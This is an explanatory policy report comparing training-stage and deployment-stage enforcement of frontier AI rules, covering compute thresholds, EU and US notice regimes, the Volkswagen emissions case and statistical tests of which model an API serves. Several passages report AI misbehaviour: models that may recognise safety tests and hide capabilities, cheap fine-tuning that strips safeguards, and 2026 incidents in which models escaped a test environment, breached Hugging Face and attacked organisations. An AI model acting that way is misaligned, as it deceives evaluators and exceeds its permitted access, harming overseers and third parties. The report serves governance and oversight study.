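# Detecting and enforcing AI rules at the training stage and at the deployment stage

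## What it means to regulate AI at training or at deployment

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks for users. Few companies make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten and the cost of a system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A government that wants to limit the risks of these models can attach legal duties to making a model (training) or to offering it to other people (deployment). This choice would affect what inspectors look for, where they look and how much time they have to act on what they find.

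### From pretraining to release

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It begins with pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips process a body of text close to the size of the public internet. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After each batch of text, the software compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way because runs routinely fail and have to restart from the last good copy.

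Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, engineers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for answers that people prefer or that solve a problem correctly. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the computation, but that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. For the purposes of regulation, a training run includes both phases, because it is the computation that creates or substantially improves a model, from its start to the finished weights.

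Staff can use the model as soon as it works at all, months before the public hears of it, which is called internal deployment. The company may use the model to write code or run experiments to help develop its successor, or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, to make money on the financial markets. Meanwhile, employees and invited outsiders test it. Some measure whether it can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, and others, called red teams, try to provoke it to misbehave.

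A company that releases a model usually keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests to them, so it can withdraw the model later. Some companies instead publish the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can then run the model. Either way, the model can change after release, so a test on release day measures it only as it stands that day. Companies ship updates, customers train the model further on their own data, and programmers connect it to tools and other models, which is called scaffolding. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites red-team studies in which a few adversarial training examples broke a model's safeguards, at a cost that could be as low as 200 dollars. It also cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that scaffolding can bring out dangerous capabilities,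 including deception and offensive hacking.

### The two gates

A training gate is a requirement that a developer must meet before or during a training run, and a deployment gate is one it must meet before offering a model to others.

A training gate could be, for example, a law that bars companies from starting to pretrain a model until they can protect the resulting weights from theft. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, voluntarily did something similar in 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). No security incident had prompted the delay. To enforce such a law, an authority would have to know when the run was due to begin, whether it had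 begun, and whether the security was in place, all of which is information held on private premises.

One way to regulate AI at deployment is to require companies to give a model to government evaluators before releasing it. In the United States, this is voluntary. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that created a framework for companies to share frontier models with federal evaluators, but expressly ruled out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

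Some requirements don't fit neatly into either training or deployment regulation. Lotz reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a pause of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. During such a wait, the model is complete but nobody outside the company has it, so a gate on external deployment would not apply. The wait restricts internal deployment in order to slow the training of the next model.

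### Seeing a breach, proving it, and acting in time

People who call a rule "unenforceable" may mean that nobody would notice a breach, that nobody could prove one, or that proof would come too late for any useful response. A rule can have one of these problems and not another.

If a company releases a model without a required review, the violation is visible the same day because the product is on sale. The authority can prove it by checking its own list of the models that companies have submitted. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, classify submission for review as relatively easy to verify and a company's fidelity to its own safety promises as hard to verify. The authority's remaining options depend on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the company's computers, the authority can order it switched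 off, but this doesn't undo what users have already done with it. If the company published the weights, an order can't recover the copies that others have already downloaded.

Suppose a company starts a large training run without the required security. Outsiders may notice a delivery of chips, a jump in electricity use or an uneasy employee, and still be unable to show what the chips are doing. Proof has to come from records, people or access to the site. If the authority gets that proof in the third week of a three-month run, it can stop the run before the finished model exists, which no check at deployment can do. If the proof comes a year later, the company already has the model, may have lost a copy to thieves, and may have used it to build another.

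How much the lost time matters depends on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that prevention is most valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, as in a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. With slower harms, such as those from a biased loan-approval system, there is time to watch, learn and correct, and society avoids the burden of a preventive rule based on a wrong guess about the danger.

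A detection method's performance depends on its detection probability, which is the chance that the authority notices a given breach, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of lawful activity that the method wrongly flags. A good method needs a high detection probability and a low false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones, because lawful activity is much more common than breaches. Suppose that data centres are running 1,000 lawful jobs and 10 unlawful training runs, and that a monitoring method has a detection probability of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 9 of the unlawful runs and 50 of the lawful jobs. Only about one in seven of the 59 alarms is real, and each of the others leads to an investigation of an innocent company. Setting the method to react only to stronger signals might reduce the false-alarm rate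 to 1 percent and the detection probability to 60 percent. The method would then raise 16 alarms, 6 of them real, and miss 4 unlawful runs.

The chance of detection also depends on time. If an authority has a 30 percent chance of spotting an unlawful run in any one month, and the months are independent, its chance of spotting the run is 51 percent within two months and about 66 percent within three. If the run lasts three months, the 66 percent includes discoveries made too late to stop anything. These can still support a penalty, and Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment.

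### The case for regulating uses

The debate over whether to regulate AI at training or at deployment predates the current models, and not everyone in it argues about enforcement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the law to address harmful uses and leave development alone, and its argument is largely about cost. It says burdens on development would give incumbents another advantage, because startups can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules as big companies can. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) takes this worry further, arguing that if AI does become powerful enough to be catastrophic, rules that try to make the models themselves safe could produce an extreme imbalance of power that nobody may be able to undo.

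Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating the uses of AI within a country is feasible and already under way, but that development is harder to regulate because of what he calls the verification problem. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants, count fissile material and detect test explosions. AI development is harder to inspect because, he writes, it can be done in a bedroom, the methods are in the open literature, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. From outside, training a mid-sized model on rented cloud computers also looks the same as running a weather forecast.

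Curl and Rozenshtein, by contrast, note that the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres, some of which are visible in satellite images. Their account and Koonin's conflict less than they seem to, because a satellite can find a data centre without revealing what runs inside it, and nobody trains a frontier model at home. Koonin's argument is strongest against attempts to control development worldwide, or to control smaller models anywhere. He would still require frontier developers in the United States to document capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open those files to a government body. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

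Others favour use-based rules because the technology is unreliable. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think hard guarantees of good behaviour from AI systems are practically impossible, so they would put guardrails around the systems' use and its consequences. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues against certifying a system once, before deployment, because the certificate would have to anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, takes the milder view that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models.

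### The case for acting before release

The opposing camp's main argument is that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. CFG points out that a company may learn only from its own tests that a new model is hazardous, and may sensibly decide not to release it. The model is then still on the company's computers, where thieves could steal it or staff could release it by accident. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts, but it does not explain how an authority would check those guarantees.

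MacCarthy and Beier (2026) base their argument in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* on events in the summer of 2026, when models being tested broke into outside systems before their developers had released them. They doubt that companies will fix this alone, since a company that slows down when its rivals don't may permanently lose its position.

Some proposals go beyond safety conditions and would regulate speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation that includes speed limits. He has also suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI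 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that incumbents would shape the rules to suit themselves. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it sensible in principle to make companies evaluate a model before they use it to develop the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had passed.

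### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a starting point. They argue against relying on use-based rules because some of the most worrying properties of AI, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and users can neither detect nor fix them. Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a material effect on access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm selects who sees the post.

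Rules that apply to particular models have a different weakness, which is that they can miss dangers arising from a company's conduct. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to screen new staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that the law cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year, and look at its conduct as a whole. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

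Koonin's objection to bank-style supervision applies here. A bank's supervisor has leverage because the bank cannot operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its weights. A spending threshold also exempts any developer below it, regardless of what that developer trains. The proposal specifies which companies the law covers but not when their duties apply, so a covered company could face a training gate, a deployment gate, both or neither.

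Curl and Rozenshtein offer lawmakers a rule of thumb rather than a position: the earlier in the supply chain a rule applies, the blunter it is. Limits on the sale of advanced chips hold back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons work, because the seller cannot know how each chip will be used. A rule about one use can leave other uses alone, but someone then has to monitor uses, possibly at enormous scale and without the money or motive to do it well. They place chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers at the blunt end, and model developers at the more precise end with the businesses that build products on the models. A requirement that developers must meet before training can therefore be precise in what it demands but blunt in how an authority enforces it. For example, a duty to secure the model's weights before a large training run burdens only the few companies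 that attempt one. If the authority cannot see inside those companies and restricts chip sales instead, it burdens every chip buyer.

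## Defining the training run that a rule covers

A duty to secure a model's weights before a large training run works only if an inspector can tell which runs are large and when the duty began. European and American rules measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a duty applies. Lawmakers also have to choose what triggers the duty, which could be the developer's plan to start a run above the threshold, the run crossing it, or the end of the run. That choice determines what an inspector would have to prove, and most of the evidence is in the developer's own files.

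### Planning, crossing and finishing

A trigger at the planning stage gives an authority the most time to act, but intentions are hard to prove. The authority would need budgets, emails or testimony showing that managers had settled on a run of that size, and the company could reply that they were only exploring the idea. The evidence improves once the company allocates chips to the run, because the allocation leaves a dated record, such as a cloud reservation or an entry in the schedule of the company's own cluster (a group of linked machines). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reason that nobody spends so much on computing without planning it. They estimate that developers typically settle the allocation three to four weeks before training, and that one to three weeks before final pretraining they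 know with enough certainty that the model will exceed the threshold.

A law could require a developer to estimate a run's total FLOP in writing before committing chips to any run above, say, a tenth of the threshold, and to file the estimate if it exceeds the threshold. If the developer reserved the chips on 3 March and has no estimate from that date or earlier, an inspector can prove a breach without having to show intent. A deliberately low estimate is harder to catch, and the best evidence of one would be a reservation for many more chip-hours than the estimated run needs.

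Nothing visible happens in a data centre when a run crosses a threshold. To prove that a run crossed it, and on which day, an authority needs either logs of how many chips the run used, for how long and at what utilisation, or the training software's count of the tokens processed. The developer usually holds both. Crossing the threshold is still useful as a second trigger, because it catches runs that use more compute than the developer honestly estimated.

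A developer's figures for a run are most reliable after the run ends, when it knows what it actually did. If the company releases the model, outsiders can also compare its test scores with those of models whose training compute they know, and Erben and colleagues suggest using this comparison to find undeclared runs. But by then the model exists, and the developer has a lot of control over when a run counts as finished. It can use saved copies of the weights while the run continues, and if it always plans another round of post-training, the run might never end. Erben and colleagues recommend separate notices when the developer allocates the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. Only the first comes early enough for a training gate, but the authority can compare it with the figures in the later ones.

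### Estimating the size of a run

For a text model that uses all its parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on every token, a simple formula gives the size of the run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from adding the operations in the two parts of each training step. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4.

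Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the model's provider then takes on extra duties. Llama 3.1 405B's training run used almost four times that amount. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the same run reached only 38 percent of that. At a steady pace, Meta would have crossed the European threshold about a quarter of the way through the run, or on day 24 if the run took 90 days.

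The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let providers estimate training compute from their hardware use. The provider multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes the chips ran at half that speed, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, the total would be 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and an outsider would struggle to tell which figure was right.

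Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both results, use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) and treat a large gap as a reason to investigate. The Commission instead lets providers choose a method, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith, give no notice, and turn out to have used 1.2 × 10^25. A law could avoid many such disputes by requiring notice at half the threshold or above, but providers would then have to file more notices.

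### What goes into the total

The formula suits pretraining but undercounts reinforcement learning, in which the model first generates the answers it learns from. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best 10. Generating takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so the formula counts only 60 of every 260 operations. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues, who would count both.

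The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model. If a provider generates 100 answers and keeps only 10 for training, it has to count the computation for all 100. But the provider can leave that computation out if the data is publicly accessible, because public synthetic data may be hard to distinguish from other public data. A provider near the threshold could exploit this exception by publishing its dataset.

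Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, raises a similar problem. The Commission doesn't count the training of the larger model towards the smaller one's total. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train the large model and 5 × 10^24 to train the small one, and the small one would fall below the European threshold even though much of its ability came from the large one. The large model still has its own total, so the omission matters most when the law doesn't cover that model, for instance because the company never sells it.

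Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, counts towards the original total if the original provider does it. Another company that fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Useful fine-tuning can take much less. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's post-training of the model took about 1 percent of the pretraining compute. They also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 percent using about 2 percent of its original training compute.

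Adding up successive runs creates the hardest problem for an inspector. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, continues training it with 3 × 10^24 and then spends 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total crosses the European threshold during the last and smallest job, so anyone watching for a single large run would miss it. To prove the total, the inspector needs records showing which weights each job started from. Counting each run separately would make the inspector's work easier, but developers could then avoid the duty by stopping and restarting training.

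The Commission also leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to measure what made the model capable. But they make a breach harder for outsiders to prove, because all this work runs on the same chips and a developer can attribute disputed chip-hours to experiments.

### The notice that the EU requires

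Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, which aren't binding but describe how it will enforce the Act, the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pretraining run starts, because they plan such runs and allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life.

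Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks ahead. If so, a provider that uses the full two weeks will send its notice between a week before the run starts and a week after. The provider does not need approval to begin. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe the method used. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the length of the run, the number and type of chips, how heavily the provider expects to use them, and the model's basic architecture, so that the authority could redo the calculation.

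This is self-reporting, but if a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the provider. It has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests three weeks after that date.

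### The American experiment with self-reporting

The United States tried an earlier trigger in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, which are broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protection of the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The wording was awkward to enforce because a company that kept its plans quiet had arguably demonstrated no intent, and because the default threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which describes a finished model.

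In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a lasting system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would email BIS every quarter about any run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. A plan with a time limit is easier to prove than an intent, but a quarterly report could be due after a short run had ended. For example, if a company decided on 20 April to start a run in early May and finished it within nine weeks, its first report would be due on 15 July.

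The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters among the things companies had reported to the department. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, allows the government to inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. But the procedure that BIS proposed relied on written questions. Officials would send incomplete answers back for clarification, but there was no set step for testing whether an answer was true. There appears to be no public account of officials comparing a reported plan with a developer's logs.

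More than seven months after the survey, BIS put the number of companies above its thresholds at between zero and 15. Confidentiality may explain the range, but it was too wide for outsiders to judge whether every company that should have reported had done so. BIS also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. Companies therefore had few large runs to hide, and declaring one meant paperwork rather than a delay. Their cooperation is weak evidence that they would declare runs under a stricter rule. A new order rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

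The order's separate duty to report large clusters had a better chance of working, because a cluster has a physical location. The duty applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 percent of it. The reports would therefore show where a reportable run could happen, unless a developer spread the run over several smaller clusters.

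### Whether compute still predicts capability

Counting FLOP is useful only if larger runs produce more capable models. The evidence that they do is strongest for pretraining. Erben and colleagues reproduce data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which larger runs led to better predictions of text. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks, but less strongly, and it predicts any single ability poorly.

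Most of the evidence against defining covered runs by their training compute comes from what happens after pretraining. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model into post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. Some models also do better when they use more compute on each question, which the training total doesn't include. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

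How damaging this is depends on the threshold's purpose. A fixed number of FLOP is a bad way to identify every model with a particular dangerous ability, and it gets worse each year. It is a better way to identify the few developers at the frontier, because they have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger runs, and post-training still seems to need a strong pretrained model. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold for this second purpose, aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewed twice a year.

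They also recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many less advanced ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

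Test results would indicate a model's danger better than FLOP does, but nobody can test a model before it exists. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but the extra duties then start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

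## Checking models after release

Once a company offers a model to the public, anyone with an account can test it. An authority needs no warrant or informant to learn that the model exists, and it can read the public safety documents. In the EU it can also demand the weights and keep the model off the market. How much these options help depends on how soon somebody notices a problem and whether a remedy still works by then.

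### Comparing a developer's documents with its conduct

The easiest check is to read what a developer has published and look for contradictions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or hiding what they can do. The group said the model had reached the high-risk level and OpenAI didn't appear to have added those safeguards before release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only for models that can also operate on their own for long periods, but admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous.

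The group could complain within days of the release because it relied on documents that OpenAI had published. It was less certain that the complaint would lead to a remedy. On 10 February, Fortune reported that the state attorney general's office was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

A developer that writes its own framework decides how precise its promises are. An authority could prevent some disputes over what those promises mean by asking the developer to clarify vague wording when the framework first appears, before any release depends on it. A false report that safeguards were in place would be harder to catch, because the developer's documents would agree with each other. The authority would need internal records or a test of the model itself.

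### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

The best-known example of outsiders finding that a certified product behaved differently during testing comes from the car industry. A carmaker can't sell a vehicle in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that its emissions are within the limits. The carmaker runs the tests itself, following a published procedure, and sends in the results with a signed statement.

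Volkswagen's engineers couldn't build a diesel engine that met the limit for nitrogen oxides and would also sell, so they wrote software that recognised the published test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the emissions controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the software cut them back and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with model year 2009. The EPA certified them based on what Volkswagen employees had written in the applications, according to the department's plea agreement with IAV, an engineering firm that helped design the software.

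The tests that exposed this were meant to show European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in America. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) puts the value of the contract at about $69,000. Between March and May 2013, the researchers drove two Volkswagens and a BMW around California with portable measuring equipment. They also put the Volkswagens through the standard test in a state laboratory. Both Volkswagens emitted no more than about half the permitted nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but many times the limit on the road.

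The team presented its data in March 2014, and Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) delivered the final report that May. California's regulators and the EPA then questioned Volkswagen for about a year and a half, while its employees blamed technical faults. During that time the company also sent out a software update, supposedly to improve the cars, that made them better at recognising a test. Volkswagen's engineers confessed on 3 September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

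The EPA could stop future sales quickly. It refused to certify the model year 2016 diesels, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016), and Volkswagen couldn't sell them without a certificate. Fixing the cars already on the road took much longer. The earliest had been polluting for more than six years when Volkswagen confessed. The timeline in the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the first approved repair 16 months later, in January 2017, and others as late as July 2018.

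Certification failed because the carmaker ran the test and knew exactly what it would be. The researchers succeeded by driving the car in conditions that the software treated as normal use, and Carder and colleagues later suggested surprise test cycles or cycles that change regularly. AI auditors can copy the idea, but they have less control over what they test. The researchers controlled the car they drove in Los Angeles, whereas a hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer sees every question and which account sent it. The researchers could also compare their readings with a legal emissions limit of about 0.04 grams per kilometre. Few AI rules contain such a number, so an auditor could find that a model behaves differently in normal use than in tests and still be unable to prove a breach.

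### Testing which model an interface serves

A company could pass a review with one model and then sell access to another, perhaps because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Customers reach most models through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a question and returns text, so they never see the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for detecting such a substitution in *Model Equality Testing*. The test relies on the characteristic pattern in how a model's answers to the same question vary.

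The auditor sends a set of prompts to the API and the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. Three averages of these counts go into the test:

difference = average within the API's answers + average within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average between the two sets

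Suppose answers are 50 tokens long and two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If the API serves the right model, an API answer and a trusted answer should also match at about 12 positions, and the difference is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9 positions, the difference is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly splits all the answers at random into two new sets and recalculates the difference. If fewer than 5 percent of these random splits give a difference of at least 6, the auditor concludes that the API is serving something else, a rule that sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

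With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting various alterations to a model. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. It flagged 11, when chance alone would have produced one or two flags.

An honest service can still be flagged. Providers often store weights at lower numerical precision to save money, or change a setting that makes answers more or less varied. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran a genuine model in nine legitimate configurations and applied six existing tests. Each test raised false alarms in at least one configuration, and three flagged the honest service every time it switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Collecting more data increased false alarms in tests that compare a service with a single reference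 configuration, because a larger sample also makes harmless differences easier to detect. *CertClaim* proposes listing the permitted configurations in advance and flagging a service only if none of them explains all the evidence. For that model, this cut the false-alarm rate from 69 percent to 1.4 percent. A regulator using such a test would therefore have to make developers declare their configurations.

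Providers can also swap models for only some requests, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) identifies as a weakness of identity tests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by scoring each answer separately. The auditor runs the claimed model and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for settings that shift all the answers together, the auditor counts the ones that remain very surprising. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. But in one experiment the test almost never detected the claimed model's predecessor, even when the predecessor answered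 a quarter of the requests.

An authority that repeats an audit and acts on any alarm is more likely to catch a substitution, but also more likely to flag an honest provider. In the hardest of *API-TAIL*'s four main comparisons, one audit had a 33 percent chance of catching the substitution and up to a 3.5 percent chance of flagging an honest provider. Five independent audits would raise the chance of catching it to about 86 percent and the chance of a false alarm to as much as about 16 percent.

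These checks work best on resellers and on hosts of models with published weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to leading models, and 11 of the 24 endpoints they checked failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, one of Google's models scored 84 percent through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. An authority might struggle to act against these resellers, since anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services the researchers identified.

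Checking the developer of a closed model is harder because the only public reference is the developer's own API. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's answers with its earlier ones. An authority could collect a large set of answers on the day it evaluates a model and compare new answers with them every month. Alternatively, it could keep a copy of the weights if it has the legal power to get one.

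### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to request documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, its AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The AI Act doesn't require providers to get approval before they release a model.

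The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This deals with part of the Volkswagen problem, because a provider that can't see the evaluators' questions will find it harder to prepare special answers.

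If the Commission finds a breach, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the provider withdraw it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order covers only the EU, so the provider could still sell the model elsewhere.

Before August, the Commission relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider that refuses an information request or blocks an evaluation now risks a fine for that alone. But for models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

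The EU's AI rules faced their first big test after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information, and Euronews covered the case on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and might open formal proceedings that month or in January.

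More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, there was still no formal case or remedy. Doubt about whether the Act applies may explain part of the delay, since the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. The public learned of the breaches because the companies reported them, and testing the models that customers could buy would not have revealed them.

### Models that change after an evaluation

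Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the channel the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name but gave different results. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four-fifths of its original size.

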